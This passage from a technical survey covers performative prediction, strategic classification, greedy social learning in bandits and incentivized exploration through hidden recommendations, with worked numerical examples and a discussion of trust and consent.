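They also found that a learner that draws the same number of new samples each round never settles, even in the easy case, because each update fits the noise in the latest batch. To settle, it can collect more samples each round than in the last, or add a growing penalty for moving away from the previous rule. Another penalty, on the size of θ, can make retraining converge to the optimum itself, but setting it correctly requires knowing how the mean and spread respond to the rule.

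*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports a result by Anagnostides and colleagues from the same year that finding a single stable rule is PPAD-hard when responses are strong enough that ε exceeds γ/β. No known algorithm can find one efficiently in every case. Sudden jumps in the map are also common, because institutions often act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students with a predicted chance of graduating below a cutoff get extra help, and the actual chance jumps at the cutoff.

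They avoid this problem by letting the principal draw its rule at random from several. They prove that if a learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, an even mixture of all the rules it has used is within regret/T of being stable, whatever the distribution map. Ordinary regret is enough for the proof because stability requires only that no other rule would have done better on the data that actually appeared. It is not a fair test of which fixed rule would have been best, since a different rule would have changed the data.

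In the traffic example, a forecaster who fits all past days instead of just the last one will stay near a 50 percent chance of a jam, and a mixture of forecasts just above and just below 50 percent is very nearly stable. For decisions about people, mixing has a drawback, because two identical applicants may face different rules. It also doesn't solve the problem at 0.70, since a stable mixture can be as far from the optimum as a stable threshold.

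### Gaming and improvement

In the score example, raising a score never makes anyone qualified. Suppose instead that people raise their scores by learning, so that anyone who reaches 0.60 is qualified. With a threshold of 0.60, everyone who starts at 0.40 or above learns enough to get in, so 60 people in 100 are qualified and every decision is correct. With a threshold of 0.80, which was best against gaming, every decision is still correct, but only 40 people in 100 are qualified. The 20 who start between 0.40 and 0.60 don't learn, because reaching 0.80 would take more effort than getting in is worth to them.

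A log collected before anyone responds is the same in both versions, with the same scores and the same people qualified. What differs is the effect of changing a score, so a principal that wants to encourage improvement has to answer a causal question. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement from a rule f as

I(f) = average y after people respond to f − average y before

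They say a rule incentivizes improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. One of their examples is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it only produces more contributions if good programmers simply contribute more.

Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing improving rules requires solving a causal inference problem. Suppose a procedure could take data and how hard each variable is to change, then always find an improving rule or report that none existed. It could then be used to test whether A causes B or B causes A, by making B the outcome and A the only variable people can change. If A causes B, the procedure would find a rule, because the paper assumes that some change in a cause can always improve its effect. If B causes A, it would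 report that no rule exists. Since observational data generally can't settle the direction, the procedure must also rely on something else, such as experiments or assumptions. Changes in a published rule can provide some of the missing causal information by serving as instruments.

Basing the rule only on causes isn't enough. Miller and colleagues also give an example in which a rule uses only a consequence of the outcome and still produces improvement, because people find it easier to change the cause along with it. An exam mark doesn't make a student knowledgeable, but studying may be the easiest way to raise it. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) goes further and objects to sorting visible features into causal and non-causal, because people often change a visible feature through something hidden, which may or may not affect the outcome. For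 example, a student can raise the same mark by studying or by cheating.

Where the sorting does make sense, it determines which part of the log changes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that gaming changes both the distribution of features, p(x), and the relation p(y | x), as when families buy books to impress a school. If the rule uses only features that cause the outcome, and these are independent of the outcome's hidden causes, then p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. When people game the rule, the learner can work out the best classifier from the original data and a model of how people respond. When the features are causal, the learner needs to know p(y | x) at the feature values people move to, and the old log may contain hardly anyone with those values. Horowitz and Rosenfeld therefore favour rules that lead some people to move to values with little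 data, so that their outcomes can inform the next round of training.

Causal features can also protect a rule against people who try harder than the principal expected. Suppose borrowers with family support repay if they earn at least 50,000, those without it repay if they earn at least 70,000, and the bank can't see who has support. The bank requires 70,000. If people can raise their income by 20,000, everyone who starts at 50,000 or more gets the loan and repays, and everyone else would have defaulted. If they can raise it by 30,000, more people get loans, and they all still repay. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, assuming that hidden factors matter only within a limited range and that people can move out of that range. The second condition fails if borrowers can add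 only 10,000, and the bank then wrongly rejects some who start between 50,000 and 60,000.

Without those conditions, a rule based on causal features still has bounded error after people respond, while a rule that uses other correlated features may not. However, the causal rule loses whatever information the other features carry about the hidden factors. Góis and colleagues also find that a bank that anticipates responses approves fewer people, so borrowers lose at first, although they can gain overall if defaulting later would cost them enough. In their experiments, which use synthetic and partly synthetic data, they assume the bank knows which features are causes.

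Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, consider a middle case, in which a higher score raises the probability of being qualified. They prove that the most accurate threshold then lies between the one that ignores responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. In their tests on US census income data, the error was 40.6 percent for an ordinary classifier, 19.5 percent for one that anticipated only gaming, and 6.4 percent for one that also anticipated improvement. On law school data, however, anticipating only gaming gave an error of 30.1 percent, against 5.3 percent for the ordinary classifier. The researchers simulated both the responses and the improvement, assuming that people who change their features become like those who had such features all along. The tests therefore don't show whether changing those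 features causes people to improve.

### Who moves first

Sometimes people change the outcome directly, and their features change as a result. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, study a labour market in which workers can pay to acquire a skill and employers see only a noisy test of it. Suppose 80 percent of skilled workers and 30 percent of unskilled workers pass, and the job is worth 10. Becoming skilled raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points, which is worth 5, so workers train if it costs them less than that. An employer who reacts takes the current share of skilled workers as given and ends up at a stable hiring rule. An employer who anticipates the workers' choice can set the pass mark to make training more attractive. In the basic model, anticipation gives employers better results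 and leads more workers to acquire the skill. In simulations of a more elaborate market, anticipation lowered workers' overall welfare.

A stable rule in this market is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does its best given what the other is doing, while the optimal rule is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the employer as leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* shows that which side leads depends on how fast each adapts relative to the other. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can adapt fully to it, and an owner who foresees this is the leader. If the owner retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers become the leaders and should choose messages according to how the next filter will treat them. Ride-share drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise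 fares, and logging back on.

The learner can do better by following. In one of that paper's examples, agents shift their features to raise the outcome that a linear regression predicts for them. If the true coefficients have length 1 and agents can shift by up to 2, gaming adds 0.40 to the learner's loss when the learner leads, but only 0.25 when the agents lead. The agents also benefit from leading, since it raises their predicted outcome by 0.50 instead of 0.40. When they lead, they shift by only 1, because they know that the learner will put less weight on features that they distort heavily. These numbers depend on the regression having no constant term, which would let the learner subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. The agents also have to act as a group, because one spammer among thousands has almost no effect on the next filter.

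The learner that got stuck at 0.70 updated slowly enough to lead, since everyone had responded before each refit. But it behaved like a follower because it chose each threshold as if the logged scores would not change.

### Estimating the response instead

In that learner's first log, with the threshold at 0.60, nobody had a score between 0.40 and 0.60, which suggests that people can raise their scores by up to 0.20. If the learner assumes that this limit is the same for everyone and at every threshold, it can calculate from that log alone that a threshold of 0.80 will produce no errors, and set the threshold to 0.80 directly.

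This is the simplest form of a two-stage method, which estimates the distribution map and then chooses the rule that would be best if the estimate were correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes several alternatives. Performative gradient descent estimates how the performative risk changes with θ and adjusts θ to reduce it. Other methods first infer people's costs and benefits and then derive the map from those, much as the Kenyan researchers did with payments for phone use. Robust methods choose a rule that still does well if the estimated map is somewhat wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most of these methods rest on different assumptions and suit different situations, so they don't compete with one another.

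A principal that doesn't want to model how its rule changes the data can try slightly different rules and keep what works. This is slow, because in each round the principal has to deploy a rule and wait for people to respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* proves a bound on average regret for one such method. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

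Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, learn more from each round by modelling individuals. One deployment shows the map at only one value of θ, and a modern policy may have thousands of parameters. But a college applicant can change only a few things, such as a language test score, and needs to know only how the college would treat her at each possible score. Chen and colleagues train a model to predict which score a person will present, given the college's decision at each score, and use it in place of the map to improve the policy. A round with 10,000 applicants then provides 10,000 observations of behaviour. They tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data. It relies on people choosing among a small number of options, and its predictions for a policy very unlike those already deployed depend on the accuracy of the behaviour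 model.

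## People who choose whatever looks best now

People can also distort a log without changing any of their features, by choosing for themselves. Suppose a principal gives no advice and only publishes the results of earlier choices, as a review site does. Each newcomer is myopic, so she reads the results, takes the option that looks best, and adds one result about that option to the log. Together, these people carry out what bandit researchers call the greedy algorithm, which never explores on purpose. A lender that lends only to applicants who look creditworthy does the same, and it never learns whether the others would have repaid.

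### One failed trial

Suppose everyone knows that a familiar option succeeds half the time. A new option succeeds 60 percent of the time, but all anyone knows about it is the result of one early trial. That trial fails with probability 0.4. If it does, the new option's average is zero, and everyone who chooses by averages takes the familiar one. Their results contain no information about the new option, so its average stays at zero. Each of them gives up 0.1 successes on average, so the expected loss is at least 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 successes per person however many people come, or 40,000 successes for a million people.

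The actual loss is larger, because an early success only postpones the danger. Suppose people prefer the new option when the two look equal, and so keep taking it until its failures outnumber its successes. The chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, counting the cases in which the first trial fails. More early trials help, but slowly at first:

| Early trials of the new option | Chance that its average starts below one half | Chance that people abandon it sooner or later |
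|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Luck in the other direction does no lasting harm. If a bad option starts well, people take it, and their results soon expose it.

### Sampling failures

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that such failures are the general rule when the options are unrelated and the same option is best for everyone. In their model, T people arrive one at a time and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person sees all earlier results, including N₀ initial trials of each option. In an n-sampling failure, at most n people choose the better option, so in a 0-sampling failure nobody does.

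People in this model need not go by averages. Each person may value an option at any number in the range

average ± √(η / number of trials)

and then takes the option she values most. The parameter η sets the width of the range, which contains the true success rate with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), or 73 percent for η = 1. Banihashem and colleagues call such people η-confident. If everyone is η-confident, they prove that

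P(0-sampling failure) ≥ C₁ · √((1 + η)/N₀) · e^(−C₂(η + N₀Δ²))

where Δ is the gap between the two success rates, and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The theorem requires success rates that are not too close to 0 or 1, and enough initial trials for the given η. With fewer trials, a similar result holds, except that a limited number of people may try the better option before the rest give up on it.

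The bound doesn't depend on the number of people, T. Regret is therefore at least Δ times this probability times T, so it grows in proportion to T, whereas a good bandit algorithm can keep it to the order of log T.

The proof considers the case where the better option's first trials go badly and, independently, the worse option's average never falls much below its true rate. The second event has a positive probability even over unlimited trials, because an average fluctuates less as results accumulate. When both happen, even someone who takes the most favourable view of the better option and the least favourable view of the worse one prefers the worse one.

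Optimists, who value each option at the top of its range, fail less often. In the example, an optimist with η = 1 values the new option at 1 after one failure and at 0.5 after four. People like her stop choosing it after five straight failures, which have a probability of about 1 percent. With η = 2, they stop after nine, which have a probability of about 1 in 4,000. Longer runs of mixed results can also make them stop. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this exponential improvement holds in general, but for any fixed η, their bound on the loss still includes a term that grows in proportion to T. To remove that term, η has to grow like log T, as it does in UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm.

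Not everyone has to be an optimist, because the optimists generate evidence that the others eventually follow. If only a share q of people are optimists, the part of the bound that grows with T keeps the same form, and the one-time loss from learning is multiplied by about 1/q.

Pessimists, who use the bottom of the range, don't help in this way. If there are enough initial trials, their guaranteed failure probability is of the same order as for people who go by averages, however pessimistic they are. With only one trial, they can do much worse. For example, a pessimist with η = 1 would reject the new option in the example even if its trial had succeeded.

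Even people who reason correctly may never try one of the options. Suppose they start with accurate beliefs about how success rates are distributed, update them correctly, and initially expect option A to succeed 60 percent of the time and option B 50 percent. Then the probability that nobody ever tries B is at least 0.1. A's expected advantage starts at 0.1, and correct updating doesn't change it on average. When someone first chooses B, that advantage must be zero or below. If nobody ever chooses B, it is at most 1. The average can therefore stay at 0.1 only if the probability that nobody ever chooses B is at least 0.1.

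### People who explore for their own benefit

People often choose more than once, and someone who will choose again has a reason to experiment. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* studies people who each make m choices in a row and plan them optimally. Each try carries a small penalty, and people can skip a turn. If they care only about the number of successes, and the penalty is small enough, the better option is still neglected with positive probability for every fixed m. Regret again grows in proportion to the number of people.

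Suppose each person makes three choices and starts with the belief that all success rates for the new option are equally likely. If the first three trials fail, the next person estimates its success rate at 1/5. Even if her first two tries succeeded, her estimate would rise only to 3/7, which is still below one half. No results she could get before her last choice would make the new option worth choosing, so she doesn't try it. The person after her has the same information and doesn't try it either. If the new option's true success rate is 60 percent, the first three trials all fail with probability 0.064.

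The proved lower bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as m grows, but how fast the actual probability falls is an open question. One exception occurs when people can't skip turns and care only about their best result. Someone who has already succeeded is then indifferent between the options, and if she picks at random, both continue to get trials.

### When one option's results reveal another's

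So far, results for one option have carried no information about the other's true success rate. Suppose instead that people know the two success rates add up to 1.1. Anyone who sees the familiar option succeed half the time can then infer that the new one succeeds 60 percent of the time, even if its only trial failed.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for this in problems with finitely many options and finitely many possible sets of success rates. A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the true average reward of any inferior option is enough, given what people know about the structure, to show that it is inferior. If the condition holds, greedy choice has regret of order log T. If it doesn't, there is a decoy, which is another possible set of rewards where some inferior option has the same reward as in reality but is the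 best one available. With one starting trial of each option, greedy choice then has a positive probability of staying with that option forever. In the original example, a world where the new option succeeds only 30 percent of the time is a decoy, because people who take only the familiar option would see the same results there as in reality.

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where rewards are linear in an option's features and those where similar options have similar rewards. They also show that where greedy choice succeeds, almost any sensible algorithm would too. But the failure probabilities they prove can be tiny. With two options and possible rewards that differ by at least 0.1, the general lower bound is e^(−200c) for some positive constant c. The theorem therefore establishes only that failure is possible, although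 the table above shows that the real probability can be far higher than the bound.

### Exploration through variety

The case for greedy choice depends on differences between people or between the situations they face. Suppose each person in the example gets a private bonus from taking the new option, spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6. After the failed trial, the new option looks worse by 0.5, but one person in twelve has a bonus above 0.5 and still takes the option. Since the option's average can never fall below zero, at least that share of people will always take it, and its average will approach 60 percent. If the bonuses only ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, nobody would try the new option again.

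*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proves a general result of this kind. In each round, every option has a list of d features, called its context, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. An adversary may choose the contexts to make learning difficult, but random noise with standard deviation σ then shifts each feature. If all options share the same weights, greedy choice needs no starting data, and its regret over T rounds is at most of order √(Td)/σ², up to logarithmic factors. Every choice provides evidence about the same weights, and the noise varies the features enough for all the weights to be learned.

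If each option has its own weights, noise isn't enough, because a result provides information only about the option that produced it. People can still stop choosing an option that starts badly. Kannan and colleagues show that greedy choice needs some starting trials of each option, and that the number needed depends on the noise and the weights but not on T. Without these trials, regret in some cases grows in proportion to T with constant probability.

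Their proof uses two conditions. First, the contexts in which people choose an option must still vary in every direction, which is harder to satisfy than variety among all contexts. Second, once the estimates are roughly right, an option that is the best must have a fair chance of also looking best. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi had obtained a related result for two options in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017). Kannan and colleagues consider its condition restrictive, because it implies that any linear rule would regularly choose each option. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) later improved on their regret bounds for weights with a known structure.

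In simulations, *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (2024) found that a greedy bidder did well when contexts were diverse, but otherwise did about as badly as one that never bid. The 2025 characterization explains this difference for linear rewards. It also shows that diverse contexts are not enough if people know only that similar options have similar rewards in similar contexts, because decoys then exist in almost all cases.

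Koh and Li (2025), in *Balanced Social Learning*, ask how much tastes must vary for people to learn enough to choose well in the long run. In their model, each of two options has a quality of 0 or 1, and each person adds her own taste for each option, between 0 and a maximum λ. People learn enough if λ is at least 1. If λ is smaller and both options are good, there is a positive probability that people abandon one of them, and those who would have preferred it lose out.

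Slower learning can make up for limited variety. Koh and Li prove that the chance of an efficient outcome approaches 1 if each result changes beliefs only slightly, in a particular way, and if initial beliefs and tastes don't favour one option too strongly. The condition on results is met, for example, when the only bad news is conclusive but very rare. Good options then gain slowly and steadily, and none gets far enough ahead to drive out another. Reviews that quickly identify one good product may therefore keep people from learning about another.

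A principal can't safely assume that it has enough variety. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes that this is hard to verify in practice, and that such accidental exploration may fail when conditions change. For example, an option that was rightly unpopular may improve after the people who would have noticed have stopped trying it.

### The neglected option in the log

A log of greedy choices gives a good estimate of how well the popular option works for the people who take it, but it provides no new evidence about the neglected option once people stop choosing that one. Suppose a learner starts out thinking a new option is equally likely to have a success rate of 60 percent or 30 percent. After one failed trial, the probability of the higher rate falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or about 36 percent. It stays there even if a million more people take the familiar option.

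The neglected option's average is also misleading. In the example, people drop the new option as soon as its failures outnumber its successes, so the logged average of a dropped option is below one half whatever its true success rate. The number of trials is more informative. An option that people dropped after one trial could be excellent, while one that lasted a thousand trials is probably close to the familiar option in quality. This inference still assumes that the people who tried the option were typical, and private types that affect both choice and outcome would confound it.

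The amount of detail in the log also matters. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, model consumers who check whether a firm suits them before they buy, perhaps with the help of AI agents. In the long run, either consumers collectively learn a firm's true qualities or the firm drops out and nobody inspects it again. When they varied the cost of searching in simulations with 15 firms and 5,000 consumers, most of these exits were mistakes caused by unlucky early results. Recording which check a firm failed can help consumers distinguish a caterer that was fully booked on one date from one that can't meet a common dietary requirement. In another set of simulations, where consumers could make all five checks before buying, an average of 13.3 firms survived when the log included this detail, but only 6.7 when it recorded just the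 overall result.

Better records can keep people from dropping a good option, but once they have dropped it, only new trials or results from options known to be related to it can reveal the mistake. Estimating its success rate to within about 0.1 would take roughly 100 trials. People who choose by the published averages won't volunteer for these trials, but a principal that controls what people see may be able to design recommendations that give some of them a reason to try the option.

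## Recommendations that people have reason to follow

A principal that withholds earlier results can persuade some people to try an option that everyone would otherwise neglect. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, give the example of a navigation app. Drivers know that the app has more recent information about delays than they do, so they will take a suggested route even if there is a small chance that the app is suggesting it only to measure the delay there.

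This approach is called incentivized exploration. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) credit it to Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) and to Che and Hörner, who independently studied a model with a continuous flow of consumers. In the basic version, people arrive one at a time, and a principal gives each person a recommendation. Each person then makes one choice and leaves. They know the principal's policy and their place in line, but don't see earlier results. The principal sees all the results and wants to maximize the total reward.

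### One hidden trial

Suppose option A is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and option B is worth 2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Each option is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows the values at first. On average, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4, so the first person takes A and reveals its value.

If the principal published that result, the second person would try B only if A had proved worthless. If A had proved good, she and everyone after her would choose A, and nobody would learn whether B was worth 2.

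Now suppose the principal publishes nothing. It recommends B to the second person if A proved worthless, and with probability ρ if A proved good. When she hears "B", she can't tell which case she is in. In the first case, which has probability 0.5, following gains her 0.4 on average. In the second, which has probability 0.5ρ, following costs her 0.6 on average. She has reason to follow if

0.5 × 0.4 ≥ 0.5ρ × 0.6

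so ρ can be as high as 2/3. At that value, hearing "B" lowers her probability that A is good from 0.5 to 0.4, and the two options look equally attractive. If she hears "A", she can infer that A is good, and takes it.

With ρ at 2/3, the chance that B is still untried after the second person is only 1/6. If B is still untried, the principal can always recommend it to the third person. The third person will follow the recommendation, because it is now more likely to mean that B has already proved to be worth 2. From the fourth person on, everyone gets the better option.

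| Person | Average reward if results are public | Average reward with hidden exploration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fourth and later | 0.70 | 0.80 |

By the sixth person, the total reward is higher with hidden exploration. The second person bears nearly all of the loss from exploring, and she does no better than if she had taken A without advice.

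### The incentive-compatibility constraint

In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis call a policy Bayesian incentive-compatible, or BIC, if for every option i that it may recommend and every alternative j,

E[μᵢ − μⱼ | the principal recommends i, and everyone earlier followed] ≥ 0

Here μᵢ is the true average reward of option i, and the expectation uses the person's prior and her knowledge of the policy. The constraint requires that she not prefer any other option after seeing the recommendation, which is stronger than requiring that advice be better than no advice. With three options, a recommendation of B might also raise her estimate of C, but it must not raise it so much that she prefers C to B.

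In this model, the principal gains nothing by sending richer messages, such as star ratings or excerpts from reviews, instead of just recommending an action. This follows from the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. Any message leads the person to some action, and a principal that knows her prior can work out which action that is and send only its name. If B would be her best choice after each of several messages, it is still her best choice when she learns only that one of those messages would have been sent. The argument depends on the principal knowing everything the person knows.

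There are some options that a principal can never persuade people to try. If A were worth 0.5 or 1, instead of 0 or 1, it would always be worth more than B's average of 0.4, so the principal could never get anyone to try B, even though B might be worth 2. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) proves that this is essentially the only obstacle when beliefs about the options are independent. In that case, a principal can get people to try an option if each of the others has some chance of being worse than that option's prior average.

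### Running any bandit algorithm in the background

When rewards vary from person to person, the principal needs many trials. Mansour and colleagues start by recommending A until its results could be bad enough to make B look better. They then divide the people who follow into phases of L people each. In each phase the principal recommends B to one person chosen at random, and recommends whichever option looked better after the first stage to everyone else. Apart from a minimum that depends on the number of initial results needed, this is incentive-compatible if

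L ≥ 1 + (prior average of A − prior average of B) / G

where G is B's expected advantage after A's results are in, counted as zero whenever A still looks better. In the example above, the difference in averages is 0.1 and G is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so L must be at least 1.5. One trial per 1.5 people is the same limit as ρ = 2/3.

Once the principal has enough results for every option, it can use such phases to run any bandit algorithm. In each phase, one random person gets the algorithm's recommendation, and only her result goes back into the algorithm. The others get the option that looks best given all the results from earlier phases. Mansour and colleagues call this a black-box reduction because it doesn't depend on how the algorithm works.

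The algorithm learns L times more slowly, but L doesn't grow with the number of people, T. If its regret would normally be of order √T, the regret of the whole scheme is of order L × √(T/L) = √(LT), plus the regret from the initial trials. With L = 100, the √(LT) term is ten times √T. The principal could also use an algorithm with a goal other than finding the best option, such as identifying the worst options so that regulators can ban them.

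The method also protects the logged data from confounding. The principal randomly selects people to try an unpopular option, and in this model they all comply, so private types no longer determine who tries it. Mansour and colleagues therefore present the method as a protection against selection bias.

### Thompson sampling after a warm start

Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm from 1933, recommends each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Sellke and Slivkins show that people eventually have reason to follow these recommendations even if the algorithm does not hide its exploration.

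Thompson sampling doesn't work from the first day. In the example, suppose A counts as the best option if both are worthless. B is then the best with probability 0.2, whatever A is worth. After the first person has revealed A's value, Thompson sampling would therefore recommend B with probability 0.2 in either case. The recommendation would contain no information about A, so a person who heard "B" would take A anyway. Once people have tried both options, Thompson sampling always recommends the better one, and everyone has reason to follow it.

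With noisy rewards, the principal never knows the best option for certain, but a recommendation from Thompson sampling becomes close to a statement that the option really is the best. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the algorithm is incentive-compatible once the principal has

N = C · ε⁻² · log(1/δ)

results for each option, where C is a constant. To find ε, take each ordered pair of options and calculate the expected amount by which the first beats the second, counting zero when it doesn't. The smallest of these amounts is ε, and δ is the smallest prior probability that any given option is the best. N doesn't depend on the number of people who will come later. If all options have the same prior average, no initial results are needed.

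The principal has to decide in advance when to switch to Thompson sampling. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, people could infer from the timing how the trials had gone. Suppose the initial stage spends a long time on B when B is good, and then avoids it for a while. A person who hears "B" during that later period could infer that the principal has already switched, and that B is probably bad.

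### The cost of the first samples

With a warm start, the extra regret comes only from collecting the initial results, but that can take a long time. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which A's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. B looks better only if A is worth less than 0.1. Otherwise, the principal can recommend B to the second person with probability at most 1/81.

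If the principal kept to that rate and hid one trial at random among 81 people, the trial might not happen until the 81st person. But the principal can explore more often over time, because once someone may have tried B, a later recommendation of B is more likely to mean that B is known to be good. If the principal explores as much as the constraint allows at every step, someone will have tried B by the 19th person at the latest.

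Sellke and Slivkins build an algorithm on this compounding effect. For common types of prior, the number of people it requires grows only polynomially with the number of options, but exponentially with a power of 1/σ, where σ is the smallest standard deviation among the priors. They also prove that no incentive-compatible method can avoid exponential growth of this kind, so people with firm beliefs are very hard to persuade. But when only one option is well known and the rest are new, as when new drugs compete with a standard treatment, firm beliefs about the well-known option increase the required number of people only polynomially.

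These results assume that beliefs about different options are independent. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) studies options built from d shared components, such as outfits made of separate garments. Thompson sampling again becomes incentive-compatible once there are enough results for each component, and the number needed is polynomial in d. However, the paper's methods for collecting those results can take time exponential in d, or in d³ in the general case.

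A similar barrier appears when an action is a list of d numbers and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) cites an earlier proof by Sellke that the initial exploration can take exponentially long if the set of available actions has corners. The action that looks best at first may be at a corner, and it still looks best after a little new information, so the principal can't use that information to persuade people to try another action.

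Schiffer and Sellke remove the barrier when the available actions form the d-dimensional unit ball, the set of all lists of d numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. The best action on the ball points in the direction of the expected weights, so it changes whenever that direction does. Their algorithm first finds an incentive-compatible action that points very slightly in an unexplored direction. It then repeatedly uses the rewards from the current action to find another that points at least twice as far in that direction. Even if the first step is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 100 doublings are enough. Under mild conditions on the prior, the number of people needed is polynomial in d.

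They expect the result to extend to other smooth sets of actions. It could apply to choices that people can adjust gradually, such as the mix of ingredients in a diet. It doesn't help with a choice among separate courses or restaurants, where there are no intermediate options.

### When the principal does not know what people believe

The calculation of ρ used the exact prior, which a real principal rarely knows. Mansour and colleagues also give a version that needs only the ranking of the options by prior average, a rough value for the lowest average, and a bound on one other quantity. People may then have different priors, as long as they agree on the ranking.

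*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) drops even these requirements and assumes instead that people are unsure of their place in line. Suppose the principal always recommends B to the second person and the better option to the third. Someone who knew she was second would refuse, because B is worth 0.1 less than A on average, but someone who thinks she is equally likely to be second or third would follow. If she is third, B is recommended only when it is worth 2, so her expected gain from following, averaged over both possible recommendations, is 0.3. This outweighs the expected loss of 0.1 if she is second.

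The general argument uses swap regret, which is the most that people could have gained by consistently replacing each recommended option with another, for example by taking A whenever they heard "B". If swap regret is low, someone who could be anywhere in the sequence can't expect to gain much by deviating when everyone else follows, so following is an approximate equilibrium. The principal doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs, but each person must think that every option has some chance of being clearly the best, and that rewards change only slowly. People can know roughly where they are in the sequence. Ramalingam and colleagues say that the 113,495th customer need only be unsure of their position by about 500 places either way.

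The approximation in approximate incentive compatibility matters most for options that the principal seldom recommends. Suppose average regret is 0.001, and each option has a 10 percent chance of being the best by at least 0.1. Ignoring constants and sampling error, the bound on what a person could gain by not following a recommendation is about 0.1, as large as the margin. Early users of a new service may also know that they are early.

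People may have information about the options that the principal doesn't know they have. If half of them hear from a friend how A turned out, those who learn that it is good will refuse B. Chakarov and colleagues show that if advice must suit everyone who might receive it, whatever they have heard, the principal can't explore B after a good result for A, and regret grows in proportion to the number of people. This result follows partly from how that requirement is defined, since a second person who had heard nothing would still have reason to follow a recommendation of B. In their example, a policy that sends more general messages avoids the problem, even if people may choose any option that isn't clearly inferior given what they know. They also construct cases in which no policy works.

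When people's tastes are private, the principal doesn't know which option to recommend. In *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling*, Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur (2024) have the principal draw one plausible set of values for the unknown quantities, with probabilities given by the data, as in Thompson sampling. The principal then uses a fixed, public rule to turn the draw into a message, such as scores for a restaurant's food, service and price, from which each diner works out the best choice for her tastes. Kalvit and colleagues prove that this method is incentive-compatible, in some settings only approximately, if the principal starts with enough varied data. Because the guarantee depends only on those starting data, it holds even if some people later ignore the advice.

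### Trust, rationality and consent

A principal that has just learned that A is good would like to recommend B to the second person with certainty, since everyone who comes later would benefit. If she suspects this, she learns nothing from hearing "B" and takes A. Hidden exploration therefore works only if people believe that the principal will follow its announced policy. Mansour and colleagues assume that the principal can commit to the policy, and that people either trust it to be incentive-compatible or can check that it is. Immorlica and colleagues think this requires a lot of trust, since checking takes detailed knowledge of the algorithm and difficult reasoning about probabilities.

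People may also fail to update their beliefs correctly, or refuse on principle to be the one who explores. There seem to be no laboratory or field tests of hidden exploration to show whether they do. The papers prove theorems, and the one by Immorlica and colleagues adds a small numerical study. They cite experiments in which simple averaging rules predicted well how people learn from one another, but those experiments don't show whether people follow a recommender that sometimes experiments on them. A basic test could vary ρ in the example above and check whether people stop following recommendations when it exceeds 2/3.

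The ethical defence of the method is that nobody loses by it in expectation. Mansour and colleagues call this a guarantee of fairness, because each person could ignore the advice and take whatever looked best beforehand. But this compares each person with someone who has not seen the earlier results because the principal is withholding them. In the example, publishing A's value would have raised the second person's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.7. If A is good and she gets the exploratory recommendation, the principal knowingly steers her to an option worth 0.6 less on average.

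Medical trials are the hardest case. Mansour and colleagues suggest that hidden exploration could encourage patients to take part, though they call the idea highly idealized. They note that informed consent requires disclosing some information about a trial but, to their knowledge, not its interim results, which could bias patients and doctors towards the treatment that is ahead. This risk of bias is a reason to withhold interim results from everyone, but it is weaker support for a system that uses those results to choose each patient's recommendation and relies on her not knowing them.

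### Showing people some of the results

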